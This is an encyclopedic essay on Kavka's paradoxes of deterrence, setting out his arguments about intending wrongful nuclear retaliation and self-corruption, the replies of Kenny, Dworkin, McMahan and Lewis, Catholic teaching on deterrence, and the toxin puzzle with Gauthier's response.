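# Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence: when it is right to intend a wrong act

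## What Kavka argued in 1978

Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence are three linked puzzles in moral philosophy about threats that it would be wrong to carry out. They start from an imaginary country, nation N, with a nuclear-armed rival. N's government can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening retaliation and meaning it. If the rival obliterated N anyway, retaliating would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from dominating the postwar world. It would also kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to wipe out the human race, all without saving N. The government knows this. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argued that it would be wrong for N to retaliate but right for N to form the intention to retaliate.

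A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a stated condition arises, such as "retaliate if the rival attacks". Kavka calls it a deterrent intention when someone forms it to prevent that condition from arising.

Gregory Kavka received his doctorate from Michigan in 1973, was teaching at UCLA when the paper was published, and then taught at UC Irvine until his death in 1994. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Gregory S. Kavka ’68*, his later book on the subject helped establish the morality of nuclear deterrence as a subfield of applied ethics.

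Kavka started from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it. Such a threat works only if the other side believes it, and the threatener can often make it believable by limiting his own choices. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop forces the other driver to yield, provided the other driver notices. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) added that being rational is not always an advantage in a conflict, and that someone who burns the bridges behind him may do better than someone who keeps his options open. A precommitment is a step of this sort, taken now to fix what one will do later or to give oneself new incentives for doing it. Kavka examined the moral side of the situations that Schelling had studied as problems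 of strategy.

### Special deterrent situations

Kavka's name for N's predicament is a special deterrent situation. Someone is in one when he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. He will probably have to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people if he is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. The intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would each do very great harm, of roughly similar size, or the retaliation would do less.
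4. If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The argument depends on the claim that the defender must really intend to retaliate. An attacker is deterred by his own belief that retaliation will follow, and a good enough bluff would produce that belief without anyone intending anything wrong. So Kavka has to suppose that a bluff would probably fail. N's government fears that leaks or spies would expose it. In other cases the defender may be a poor liar, or a group that has to settle its policy collectively, or the opponent may know the defender too well. Kavka admits that bluffing is usually promising and that real cases will therefore be few. But he notes that writers on strategy often insist that nuclear deterrence needs a genuine intention. If they are right, the actual balance of terror may be a real case. Even with no real cases, he thinks,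 the puzzles would show that some widely held moral doctrines are safe only as long as certain possible situations never arise.

Kavka needs a premise about utility to reach a moral verdict from these conditions. The premise is that when a very great deal of utility is at stake (his example is the difference between life and death for a very large number of people), one should do whatever has the highest expected utility, even if other moral considerations count against it. He limits the premise to preventing harm, not gaining benefits, and to cases where people will probably suffer serious injustice if one fails to do the most useful act. That act may carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

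Kavka includes the restriction to small risks to accommodate absolutists, who hold that some acts are always wrong, whatever follows from refusing to do them. An absolutist about acts can still tolerate a small chance of ending up doing one. But an absolutist might also forbid intending wrong, deliberately becoming a worse person, or knowingly running such a risk. Kavka concedes in a footnote that these stricter views would block some or all of his paradoxes.

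To apply the premise to N with invented numbers, suppose an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation adds another 50. Without the intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 60%, so the expected harm is 0.60 × 100 = 60. With the intention, the chance drops to 2%. N retaliates if the attack comes, bringing the total harm to 150, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 150 = 3. But once the attack has come, N can only choose between 100 units of harm and 150, so retaliating is worse.

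How well does the intention have to work? Write *p* for the chance of an attack when N has it. Forming the intention pays as long as

150 × *p* < 60, that is, *p* < 0.40

so the break-even point is a 40% chance of attack. Kavka's conditions are a good deal stricter than this. An intention that left a 35% chance of attack would still come out ahead, at 52.5 against 60, but nobody would say that it "very likely" deters, and a 35% chance of massacring civilians is not a small risk. The numbers also show why he has to rule out bluffing. A bluff that worked just as well would leave an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2, which beats 3.

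The relative size of the two harms matters too. In *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, a recent restatement of the model, Pustoszkin doubts that the deaths of the attacker's civilians could count for less just because their government struck first, so she drops the clause that allows retaliation to do less harm. If the harms are equal, the break-even point falls to 30%. When Kavka reprinted the essay in 1987, he reworded the condition to require that the whole calculation, including the probabilities, substantially favour the intention.

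### An intention it is right to form

Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form the intention to do something while knowing that it would be wrong to do it. It would be wrong for N to retaliate because, by definition, N would have conclusive moral reasons against it. But the premise about utility makes it right for N to form the intention to retaliate, because doing so is probably necessary, and very likely sufficient, to prevent a catastrophe that is also a grave injustice, and it brings only a small risk of killing innocent people.

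This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. Much of the moral case against nuclear weapons rests on this principle. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan describes the argument based on it as the most familiar objection to nuclear deterrence, though he rejects the argument himself. Kavka finds the principle, at least implicitly, in Abelard, Aquinas, Butler, Kant, Bentham and Sidgwick, but says that philosophers rarely argue for it, so he supplies reasons. Most people think that a would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack first is as bad as one who succeeds, and that someone who drops a wicked plan has corrected a fault. It is also natural to treat an intention as the beginning of the act and judge the two alike. Making the intention conditional does not seem to excuse it.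 A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult, and never does so only because the neighbour happens to stay polite, is about as bad as if he had been insulted and carried out the killing.

Kavka answers that deterrent intentions are peculiar. People ordinarily form an intention because they want to do the thing, or want something that doing it will bring. N's government may have no desire to retaliate. It wants to have the intention because having it deters the rival, and if deterrence works, the occasion for retaliating never arises. So the government can set out to form an intention to do evil without desiring evil as an end or as a means, though it must accept some risk of doing it.

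This rests on the argument from autonomous effects, which are effects of having an intention that do not depend on anyone carrying it out. Most intentions have no significant autonomous effects and matter mainly through the acts they lead to, so judging them by those acts works well enough. In N's case, nearly all the good is autonomous, because the intention alone deters the rival, and the Wrongful Intentions Principle does not count that good. This is a strong argument against anyone who judges intentions even partly by their consequences. It is weaker against someone who thinks a murderous intention is wrong in itself, and the example of the polite neighbour suggests that many people think so.

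Forming an intention also differs slightly from having one. The paradox concerns forming an intention, but in 1978 Kavka stated the principle as a ban on having one. In his 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he rewrote it as a ban on forming the intention, which makes the contradiction exact.

### What a good agent cannot do

Kavka argues that even if N's leaders accept all this and try to form the intention, it is logically impossible for them to succeed while remaining rational and morally good. They know that they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If they do not treat those reasons as conclusive for themselves, they are not good, and if they do but are still disposed to retaliate, they are not rational.

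Kavka argues that vowing to retaliate amounts to trying to form the intention, and that the attempt fails. A vow might conceivably leave someone disposed to retaliate, but that disposition would not be a rational intention. A rational intention has to come from one's view of the reasons for the act, and here the balance of reasons is against it. People can sometimes do things for no reason without being irrational, but not when there are weighty reasons against doing them.

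One can still call the disposition rational in the sense that having it serves one's aims. Kavka agrees, and thinks this is the source of the puzzle. A deliberately formed intention is the end of one act, forming the intention, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. The two acts usually deserve the same verdict, but Schelling's cases had already shown that they need not. For example, a small country may keep a large one out by being disposed to fight any invasion, even where fighting would be suicidal.

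A vengeful leader, who wants to punish aggressors whatever the harm to other people, can easily form the intention. So in some situations a vengeful person can perform a right action that a good person cannot. This contradicts the Right-Good Principle, that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Kavka suspects that most people take this principle to be true almost by definition, with some allowance for a good person's ignorance or imperfections. But N's leaders are not ignorant, and their goodness is what prevents them from forming the intention. One might object that an act can't be right for someone who is unable to do it. In the 1987 version, Kavka added the words "if they could" to his statement of the paradox, which answers this objection but makes the conflict with the Right-Good Principle less direct.

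### Self-corruption

Leaders who cannot decide to have the intention to retaliate can still try to become people who have it. Strategists had discussed making a threat credible by giving control of the retaliation to someone with a strong wish to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka points out that one's future self can serve the same purpose, and that if no such person or machine is available, a good agent may have to turn himself into someone who would retaliate.

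Self-corruption is deliberately making oneself morally worse, in this case to become able to intend retaliation. It requires a causal process, such as a programme of re-education, and an attitude towards oneself like that of a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Kavka concludes that in certain situations it would be right for a rational and good agent to corrupt himself, or at least to try. This contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, the principle that it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce one's own moral virtue. Many people regard preserving one's virtue as more than one duty among others, because it seems to include all the others.

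A leader who corrupts himself takes the kind of risk a mild-mannered youth takes by joining a violent gang, that he will later kill deliberately, rather than the risk of killing by accident that someone takes by rushing a patient to hospital at an unsafe speed. A leader who has learned to want revenge might also do evil things other than retaliating, so Kavka limits his verdict on forming the intention to situations in which all these risks together stay small. That may be a serious limit, because the more thoroughly the re-education works, the harder it would be to stay within it.

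Kavka answers the objection that bluffing is always a better bet than this uncertain re-education by pointing out that an agent can do both, and keep bluffing if the re-education fails. Besides, some agents, perhaps including the nuclear powers, already have the intention. For them, the same reasoning implies that moral reform would be wrong, because it would remove the deterrent. The philosopher David Lewis thought something close to this was more likely. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) called outright self-corruption artificial and instead expected "a deliberate slacking off in self-improvement", with good and evil mixed all along.

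Thomas Nagel had argued that the notion of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because if the sacrifice were justified, making it would preserve one's integrity. Kavka replies that this would follow if doing something wrong were the only way to lose one's virtue. But one can also lose it by starting a process that one expects to make one a worse person. Starting the process may be justified even though the resulting character is bad. The philosopher Donald Regan suggested to him a case that doesn't involve deterrence, in which a villain will kill many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself.

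Still, Kavka acknowledges that the conclusion is uncomfortable, and he compares three imaginary agents to show how mixed people's reactions are. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen. People respect his love of virtue but have some suspicion that he cares too much about his own purity. The second corrupts himself and prevents the disaster. People admire what he was willing to give up, but they dislike what he has become and wonder whether he was entirely good to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself and is the only one of the three who fails at what he set out to do, because his virtue goes too deep. People are inclined to admire him most.

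### Where Kavka left it

Kavka argued that our standards for judging acts conflict with our standards for judging agents. He called the three principles "bridge principles" because they let us move from judgments about what people do to judgments about what they are like, and back. All three would hold if one set of moral reasons determined every such judgment. The right act would then be the one those reasons favoured, a right intention would be a disposition to do that act for those reasons, and a good person would be someone with such intentions. N's situation does not fit this account, because N has reasons to form an intention that are not reasons to carry it out.

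The paradoxes need not trouble two kinds of moralist. An act-utilitarian, who judges each act by its consequences, can accept them and drop the bridge principles. An extreme Kantian, for whom only character and the state of the will matter, can keep the bridge principles and reject the premise about utility. Kavka thinks both views are too one-sided to capture what most people believe. He also doubts that the utilitarian gains anything by judging rules instead of acts. Without a rule about averting enormous harms, the rules would give too little weight to the consequences of momentous acts, but including such a rule brings the paradoxes back.

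The Wrongful Intentions Principle, considered by itself, seemed to Kavka to need an exception for special deterrent situations. He found it much harder to accept that virtue could be an obstacle to right action or that morality could require people to corrupt themselves. He ends the paper by admitting that he could not see "an entirely satisfactory way out".

### Three claims that cannot all be true

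Later argument has centred on the paradox about intention. In his 1987 book Kavka restated it as three claims, each of which looks true of a special deterrent situation:

1. It would be wrong to retaliate if the offence occurred.
2. It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, since nothing else will reliably prevent the offence.
3. If it would be wrong to do something under certain conditions, it is wrong to form the intention to do it should those conditions arise (the Wrongful Intentions Principle).

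If retaliating is wrong and the Wrongful Intentions Principle holds, then forming the intention to retaliate is also wrong. This contradicts the claim that forming it is permissible, so at least one of these claims must be false.

Anthony Kenny, Douglas Lackey, James Sterba and Gerald Dworkin keep the Wrongful Intentions Principle and deny that forming the intention is permissible. Kavka calls them Traditionalists. David Gauthier denies that retaliating would be wrong, although his argument concerns rationality. He holds that if it was rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it. Lewis gives up the principle, and by 1987 Kavka did as well, at least for deterrent intentions of this kind. Lewis sees no inconsistency in approving of the intention and condemning the retaliation, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. Kavka describes the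 US Catholic bishops' pastoral letter as the best-known discussion of the subject, and the bishops seem to him to endorse all three claims without noticing the conflict.

Some writers avoid the choice by denying that actual nuclear deterrence is a special deterrent situation. The existence of the weapons alone may be frightening enough to deter an attack, whatever anyone intends to do with them. If so, N's problem is still a problem for moral theory, but it has little bearing on the policy of any real government.

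## Is it wrong to form the intention? The dispute over nuclear deterrence

### Being willing to massacre

The Traditionalists hold that N's leaders may not form the intention to retaliate, however much good doing so would bring. One of them, the philosopher Anthony Kenny, argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that a condition can make an intention legitimate only if the act itself would be legitimate when the condition is met. It is all right to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, though not whatever happens, because imprisoning a convicted man is legitimate. Kenny thinks the massacre of civilians is wrong in all circumstances, so in his view no condition makes it legitimate to intend it.

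Kenny concedes that deterrence does not require national leaders to have decided to retaliate. They only have to keep the option open, and even a president does not know what orders he would give in a crisis. Kenny borrows the term "existential deterrence" from McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, for deterrence that rests on uncertainty about what could happen rather than on anything a government has declared. An enemy is afraid because the weapons exist and he can't be sure that their owner won't use them.

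Kenny still rejects the policy, because he thinks that if it is absolutely wrong to do something, it is also absolutely wrong to be willing to do it. Even if the leaders are undecided, a country can destroy its enemy only if the people in its chain of command are willing to carry out the order. Kenny regards soldiering as an honourable profession, and he finds it horrible that a readiness to kill millions should be the mark of a good serviceman.

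Kavka's argument depends on separating the effects of having the intention from the effects of acting on it. Kenny gives a practical reason to doubt that these effects would remain separate. In the Second World War, the British cabinet had time to change its mind, and it made very different decisions from any its members had planned before the war. An American president would have about thirty minutes to respond after the launch of an intercontinental missile, so peacetime plans and attitudes would largely determine what happened.

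Kenny also objects to treating one's own future crime as a risk like any other. N's leaders do this if they multiply the chance of an attack by the harm their retaliation would add. He compares this to the behavior of a man who has resolved to end an affair but keeps going to places where he is likely to meet the woman. His friends would doubt that he meant it. The comparison is fair to a government that promises never to retaliate while training its crews to do so, but less fair to Kavka's leaders, who admit they are taking the risk and can explain why.

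Kenny asks anyone who defends the deterrent what they think they should do if it failed. Someone who would surrender is fundamentally on Kenny's side, and the two can go on to discuss danger and expense. Someone who would retaliate has "murder in his heart". Kavka thinks that retaliating would be wrong, but a leader who took his advice and succeeded in forming the intention would have to answer that he would retaliate.

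### Bouncing missiles back

Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, compared six policies in order to separate the intention to kill civilians from the risk of killing them.

| Policy | What the country does | Dworkin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Intends to retaliate and makes this known | Wrong |
| Bluff | Threatens to retaliate but has secretly decided not to | Permissible |
| Retaliation machine | Builds a device that launches its missiles automatically after an attack | Wrong |
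| Mere possession | Keeps the same weapons and makes it clear that it has no plans for using them | Problematic, so far as it leaves retaliation open |
| Autoretaliator | Deflects half of the incoming missiles onto the attacker's cities | Wrong |
| Bounce-back | Deflects half of the incoming missiles to wherever they came from | Permissible |

Suppose the enemy has based many of its missiles near cities. Bounce-back might then kill as many civilians as Kavka's autoretaliator, and the risk to them beforehand would be the same. Someone who judges only by consequences has no reason to care which device a country uses, unless one is cheaper or less provocative. Dworkin does care, because only the autoretaliator relies on endangering civilians to deter. If the enemy disperses its population or builds a missile defence, the autoretaliator's owner has to find new ways of endangering them, or the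 threat is empty. But if the enemy moves its launch sites away from the cities, the owner of a bounce-back device need not do anything. Dworkin compares bounce-back to throwing a grenade back at the man who threw it, and the autoretaliator to throwing it into his neighbour's house.

Dworkin accepts an odd consequence of this view. If the device could only bounce missiles onto Switzerland, using it would still be permissible, because the attacker's civilians are no more to blame for the attack than the Swiss are.

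Dworkin also asks how one could justify the threat to the people under it. The attacker has no complaint, since one may threaten him in self-defence. His civilians do have one, unless deterrence makes them safer on the whole. American disarmament would have freed Soviet citizens from all danger of American nuclear weapons, so deterrence could make them safer only by reducing some other danger, perhaps that of conventional war. Dworkin thought nobody had evidence that it did. He adds that being the target of deliberate harm is a special wrong. People accept cars, which kill pedestrians by accident, but he doesn't believe they would accept an institution that created the same risk through acts aimed at killing.

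Dworkin's objection is a more serious challenge to Kavka than Kenny's, because it does not depend on the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Dworkin holds that nobody is entitled to threaten civilians, and that this is why nobody is entitled to bomb them. Since he does not infer that the threat is wrong from the fact that the bombing is, Kavka can't answer him by giving up the principle.

### A test from an opponent of deterrence

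McMahan criticises the argument from intentions even though he opposes nuclear deterrence himself. He asks whether the ban on intending a massacre is absolute. If it isn't, good enough consequences might justify the intention, which is all Kavka's argument requires. If it is, running a successful deterrent is just as wrong as using the weapons. McMahan finds this absurd, and he points out that people who use the argument don't seem to believe it either. Barrie Paskins, for example, called deterrence immoral but recommended only deep cuts, comparing the West to an adulterer whose mistress is "suicidally dependent" on the affair. He would hardly have recommended ending a nuclear massacre gradually, so he doesn't seem to have thought deterrence was equally wrong.

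Dworkin replies that two acts can both be unjustifiable even if one is worse than the other. It is worse to fire a pistol loaded with six bullets at a baby than one loaded with five, but nobody may do either. This seems a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, but McMahan's imaginary cases are harder to deal with.

In one of them, the leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate. The leaders of Incertia have heard the argument from intentions and deliberately leave the question open. Their enemy senses this and is more likely to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enemy has a 1% chance of attacking Sinceria, which would certainly retaliate, and a 10% chance of attacking Incertia, which would retaliate half the time. Although only Sinceria has the forbidden intention, its chance of committing the massacre is 1%, while Incertia's is 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%.

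Kenny could say that Incertia's leaders are willing to retaliate, since they have kept the option, and so are no better than Sinceria's. He has more trouble with a head of state who alone can release the weapons, is certain never to do so, and prevents an attack by bluffing. This man's weapons endanger nobody, but his officers must believe the threat and stand ready to fire, which is what Kenny condemns. Dworkin allows the bluff, arguing that the officers intend only to obey orders and the leader is not prepared to harm anyone innocent. But McMahan argues that if a leader may leave his officers with the intention to fire, voters may demand a policy that leaves their leaders with the same intention.

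McMahan concludes that the real objection to deterrence is the risk. Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk committing a massacre, or to support a policy under which one's government might commit a massacre in one's name. He allows that this objection might give way if abandoning deterrence had very much worse consequences. Kavka could accept all of this and still defend N.

### Kavka's replies

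In 1987 Kavka answered the Traditionalists mainly by showing what their examples leave out. Douglas Lackey had imagined someone who is unlikely ever to meet a member of a certain minority but intends to spit in the face of any member he does meet. This intention is plainly wrong, but it prevents nothing. In Kavka's version, your family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches you, and only your known intention to spit will keep them away. Forming the intention now seems permissible. James Sterba's example was a gunman who threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. Kavka adds that you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it for an operation to save his child's life. It is then no longer clear that the threat is wrong. Kavka's versions are so contrived that people's reactions to them may not count for much, but the original examples do not undermine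 his argument.

Kenny had relied on a remark by the Catholic bishop B. C. Butler that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise. Kenny argued that since nobody can be certain that deterrence will work, the intention to retaliate is real, and therefore wrong. Kavka replies that he never needed certainty, only a good enough chance of success. Lackey thought that with nuclear weapons one would have to be nearly certain. Kavka says this depends on how terrible the attack and the retaliation would be.

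Lackey also argued that forming the intention is like building a retaliation machine, which he took to be impermissible. Kavka replies that the machine's builder intends to prevent an attack and, at most, to risk starting a process that ends in slaughter. He thinks whether the builder may take that risk depends on the harms, benefits and probabilities. Even Dworkin, who agrees that building the machine is wrong, thinks Lackey's argument begs the question.

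Kavka is less convincing against Dworkin. He agrees that the owners of the two missile devices differ. If the enemy moved its missiles away from its cities, the autoretaliator's owner would go on endangering civilians, and the other owner would not. Kavka thinks this shows that they have different values, not that either acts wrongly. It is permissible for someone trapped in a room with dynamite to throw it out of the window, even though it could injure passers-by and it would be more virtuous to stay and face the explosion.

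The dynamite example is a poor analogy for the autoretaliator, because the man who throws the dynamite would be just as safe if the street were empty, whereas the autoretaliator deters only if there are people for the missiles to hit. So the example supports deflecting a danger onto other people, which Dworkin already allows, but not endangering them to frighten someone else. Kavka's reply about deliberate harm has the same weakness. He says we accept private family life even though some parents deliberately hurt their children, but the benefits of family life do not come from the violence. He has a stronger reply to the demand for a justification that each person at risk could accept, since a quarantine can be right even if it does the patient no good.

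### What Kavka concedes

Kavka's solution is to make an exception to the Wrongful Intentions Principle for deterrent intentions like N's. The exception also covers other "problematic intentions", his name for intentions that would be bad to carry out but have good expected effects overall because of their autonomous effects. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone who first proposed the principle had deterrence in mind.

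Kavka grants that there is something morally wrong with the intention, since it is an intention to do wrong in certain circumstances, and with the character of anyone who has it. He denies only that forming it is wrong. He therefore accepts much of what the Traditionalists want to say about people. He has to agree with Kenny that a serviceman who has come to intend a massacre is a worse man for it, and that his government has helped to make him worse for the sake of peace. McMahan thinks it bizarre to worry about this when the deterrent's potential victims are enormous numbers of innocent people. But Kenny does not weigh the harm to the serviceman's character against the policy's benefits, because he thinks a policy based on willingness to murder must be abandoned whatever its benefits are.

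### Could anyone know that only vengeance was left?

N's leaders know that retaliation would be pointless, but Lewis argued in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that no real commander could know this. After a large attack, he would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but probably not which way the wind was blowing, how many people would survive, or how much the enemy had left to fire. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining missiles, stop the war, or keep the attacker from dominating the world afterwards, but it might also be useless or provoke another attack. Lewis thought that launching it might well be right, as the best gamble given what the commander could know. In that case, people who intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it is right do not intend anything wrong. Lewis hoped and believed that the American forces intended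 only this.

If they did intend more, Lewis thought they were wrong to form that intention, because it was dangerous and deterrence did not need it. Even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would have done terrible damage, since the Soviet Union had not kept them apart from everything else, and Soviet leaders could not be sure that an angry America would stop there. The United States had deterred Stalin with a far smaller arsenal. Lewis knew that American war plans included "massive attack options", but he warned against inferring intentions from plans, because planners produce all sorts of options and a frightening plan helps to deter even if nobody means to follow it.

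Kenny calls the limited strike the most powerful ethical defence of deterrence, but rejects it because of the number of deaths. Square Leg, a British government exercise simulating a Soviet attack, assumed that no bombs fell on inner London and about five hit targets around its edge. One estimate of the likely consequences was five million dead in the London area within two months. Kenny expected a strike on military and economic targets in the Warsaw Pact countries to kill tens of millions. He also thought that an enemy would refrain from destroying Western cities in reply only if he feared an all-out attack on his own, so the limited strike would still depend on the murderous threat.

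Lewis answers that even then the threat of a counterattack meant to do some good would be frightening enough. He does not deny that the counterattack would kill vast numbers of people who were victims of the Soviet government. But he thinks it might still be right, because he believes consequences decide the matter when the stakes are high enough. Anyone who agrees with Kenny that such a strike would be murder still faces Kavka's problem of whether it can be right to intend a wrong act.

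### Leaving the decision open

Kavka considers two ways in which a country might deter without an immoral intention. Under Scrupulous Retaliation, it intends to strike only military and economic targets far from population centres. Under No Intention, it keeps its weapons and plans but puts off deciding whether to use them. He admits that the nuclear powers of his day were very cautious, so either policy might have deterred them. But he wants deterrence to work without a single failure, even against future leaders who are less afraid of risk, and he notes how long the democracies took to recognise the threat from Hitler. If a milder policy made war more likely, it could endanger the civilians it was meant to spare.

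Another problem with Scrupulous Retaliation is that the enemy can move its most valuable assets into cities if a government announces the policy. If the leaders adopt it in secret instead, the missile crews and the public go on supporting what they believe is unrestricted retaliation.

No Intention may fail to avoid the intention at all. Kavka suggests that a group intends to do something in a given situation if three conditions hold:

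1. It is physically able to do it.
2. It has plans for doing it in that situation.
3. It would probably carry out those plans if the situation arose.

The intentions of a country's individual members do not determine what the country intends. They may all intend to get one another into shelters, but if nobody has organised this properly, the country does not really intend to shelter its people. Or suppose that everyone secretly opposes retaliation and intends to refuse to take part, but wrongly believes that everyone else supports it. If enough of them would give way under pressure for the country to retaliate, Kavka would say that the country intends to retaliate although none of its people do.

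By this test, the massive attack options matter more than Lewis allowed. The United States had the weapons and the plans, so the test is what would probably have happened after an attack, whatever its commanders meant to do. Kenny, drawing on Paul Bracken's 1983 study of nuclear command, reports that commanders who lost contact with headquarters in wartime appeared to have authority to fire on their own. But Kavka's test may not pick out the kind of intention that the Wrongful Intentions Principle is about, since nobody in his example has resolved to do anything wrong.

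Kavka concludes that we do not know whether his paradox applies to nuclear deterrence, and that in one respect it doesn't matter. If reliable deterrence is possible without an immoral intention, a country can deter without breaking the Wrongful Intentions Principle. If it isn't, and the benefits are great enough, the intention falls under his exception. But he overlooks a country that could deter reliably without the intention and has it anyway. That country is not in a special deterrent situation, so the exception does not cover it, and Lewis would say it is creating a needless danger. If the superpowers were as cautious as Kavka thought, they may have been in this position.

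### Catholic teaching

In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament. In their 1983 pastoral letter, the US bishops wrote that it is not acceptable to intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence. According to McMahan, American officials had assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such". This did not satisfy the bishops, who thought the planned strikes would still kill too many people. Yet they refused to call for unilateral disarmament and gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance.

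Kavka accuses the bishops of inconsistency and explains how it came about. They were writing a collective document, under popes who had given deterrence limited approval, in a tradition that attaches great importance to intentions. Accepting deterrence only for the time being does not remove the inconsistency, because an intention that is always wrong to have is wrong to have temporarily. The bishops could have avoided the inconsistency by arguing that deterrence does not require the intention. Kenny finds a similar gap in the position of Cardinal Basil Hume, who accepted deterrence in Britain on strict conditions. Hume condemned any use of nuclear weapons against civilian targets but did not say what the people in charge should do if deterrence failed.

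The Holy See now takes a much less favourable view of deterrence. In May, Pope Leo XIV (2026) called nuclear disarmament "a service to peace and the dignity of the human family". His encyclical that month, *Magnifica humanitas*, criticised the belief that nuclear deterrence is "indispensable" to security, according to Angelus News. In July he wrote that "it is not atomic weapons that generate peace, but disarmament" (Hoffman 2026, *Pope Leo, His Church Splintered by Schism, Doubles Down on Anti-War Crusade*). If he is right that security does not depend on deterrence, no nuclear state is in a special deterrent situation, so Kavka's argument gives none of them a reason to intend retaliation.

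## Is it rational to carry the intention out? The toxin puzzle and Gauthier's answer

A paradox very similar to Kavka's moral one arises about rationality, meaning the choice of effective means to one's ends, whatever they are. Kavka stated it in his 1987 book by replacing "wrong" with "irrational" in his three claims. Retaliating would be irrational, because it would do harm without enough benefit to make up for it, but forming the intention to retaliate is rational. Yet it also seems irrational to form an intention to do something irrational.

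The moral paradox can arise without the paradox about rationality. Kavka imagines a defender who doesn't care what happens to the people around a potential attacker, but who wants serious offenders to suffer. Retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill innocent people, but it would get him the revenge he wants. So it is rational for him both to form the intention and to carry it out. Kavka noticed that writers on strategy seemed to think of whole countries this way. They worried that it would be irrational to answer a limited attack, because the enemy might strike again, but they saw no such problem with answering an all-out attack. They apparently assumed that it is irrational to bring destruction on one's own country but not on other people's.

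Kavka makes the two paradoxes coincide by stipulating that the defender has no wish for revenge and knows that the reasons against retaliating will outweigh the reasons for it. Lewis makes them coincide differently in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. He argues that if someone's ends are good, and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them irrationally, then whatever is irrational for him is also wrong.

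### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that has nothing to do with deterrence. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you intend to drink it the following afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will detect whether you have this intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. It will be in your account hours before the time for drinking, and you are then free to change your mind.

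You can't get the money by planning to collect it and leave the toxin alone, because if that is still your plan at midnight, you do not intend to drink. Planning to form the intention tonight and change your mind in the morning fails for the same reason. Perhaps, then, you will really have to drink, and a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't affect that.

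The billionaire's terms rule out the precommitments that would otherwise solve the problem, such as promising someone who would never release you that you will drink the toxin, signing a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. They also rule out hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. A promise to yourself would help only if you were one of the unusual people who never release themselves from such promises. You also can't persuade yourself that only people who drink win the money, because nobody has had the offer before or, in another version, because past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, all you can do is keep telling yourself that you will drink it.

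Kavka draws two lessons. The first is that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. If they were commands you gave yourself, you could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. But you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, and you can't intend whatever you like, just as you can't believe whatever you like regardless of the evidence. The second is that reasons to intend can differ from reasons to act, since you have, as he puts it, a million reasons to intend to drink and none to drink.

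The toxin puzzle lacks two features of deterrence that might have seemed responsible for the paradox. The intention to drink is unconditional, and the time for carrying it out will certainly come. The toxin also harms only the person who drinks it. The difficulty seems to come from an intention that has good autonomous effects but is bad to carry out.

### From a rational intention to a rational act

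David Gauthier accepted that forming the intention to retaliate can be rational, and that it can't be rational to intend an irrational act. In a 1984 paper, he concluded that retaliating is rational if forming the intention to do it offered the best prospects. This reverses the usual approach of judging an intention by the act intended. He did not deny that once deterrence has failed, retaliating does more harm than good by the retaliator's own standards.

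Gauthier used the same idea to defend morality in his 1986 book, *Morals by Agreement*. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever she expects to serve her ends best. He recommended constrained maximisation instead. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, acquiring a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it serves one's ends, and once one has the disposition, acting on it is rational.

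Lewis accepted most of Gauthier's 1984 argument but rejected this step from the rationality of the intention to the rationality of the act. Gauthier had said that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence cannot consistently reject the acts it requires, and that to call an act irrational is to say that one should not perform it. Lewis judges forming the intention and retaliating separately. He says that one should form the intention, but that retaliating would be irrational and one should not do it. He finds it sad, but not contradictory, that doing what one should might cause one to do what one shouldn't.

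In a footnote, Lewis offers Gauthier a better argument. An intention seems to be a compound of beliefs and desires about one's own future acts, so to implant one in himself, a person has to give himself a desire that will move him to carry it out. Retaliating would then satisfy one of his desires, and so would be rational. Lewis replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would not fit with his others, and retaliating would not serve his desires as a whole. This seems right if the change is small. But if re-education had altered most of what a leader cared about, he would be like Kavka's vengeful defender, and it would be hard to deny that retaliating was rational for him.

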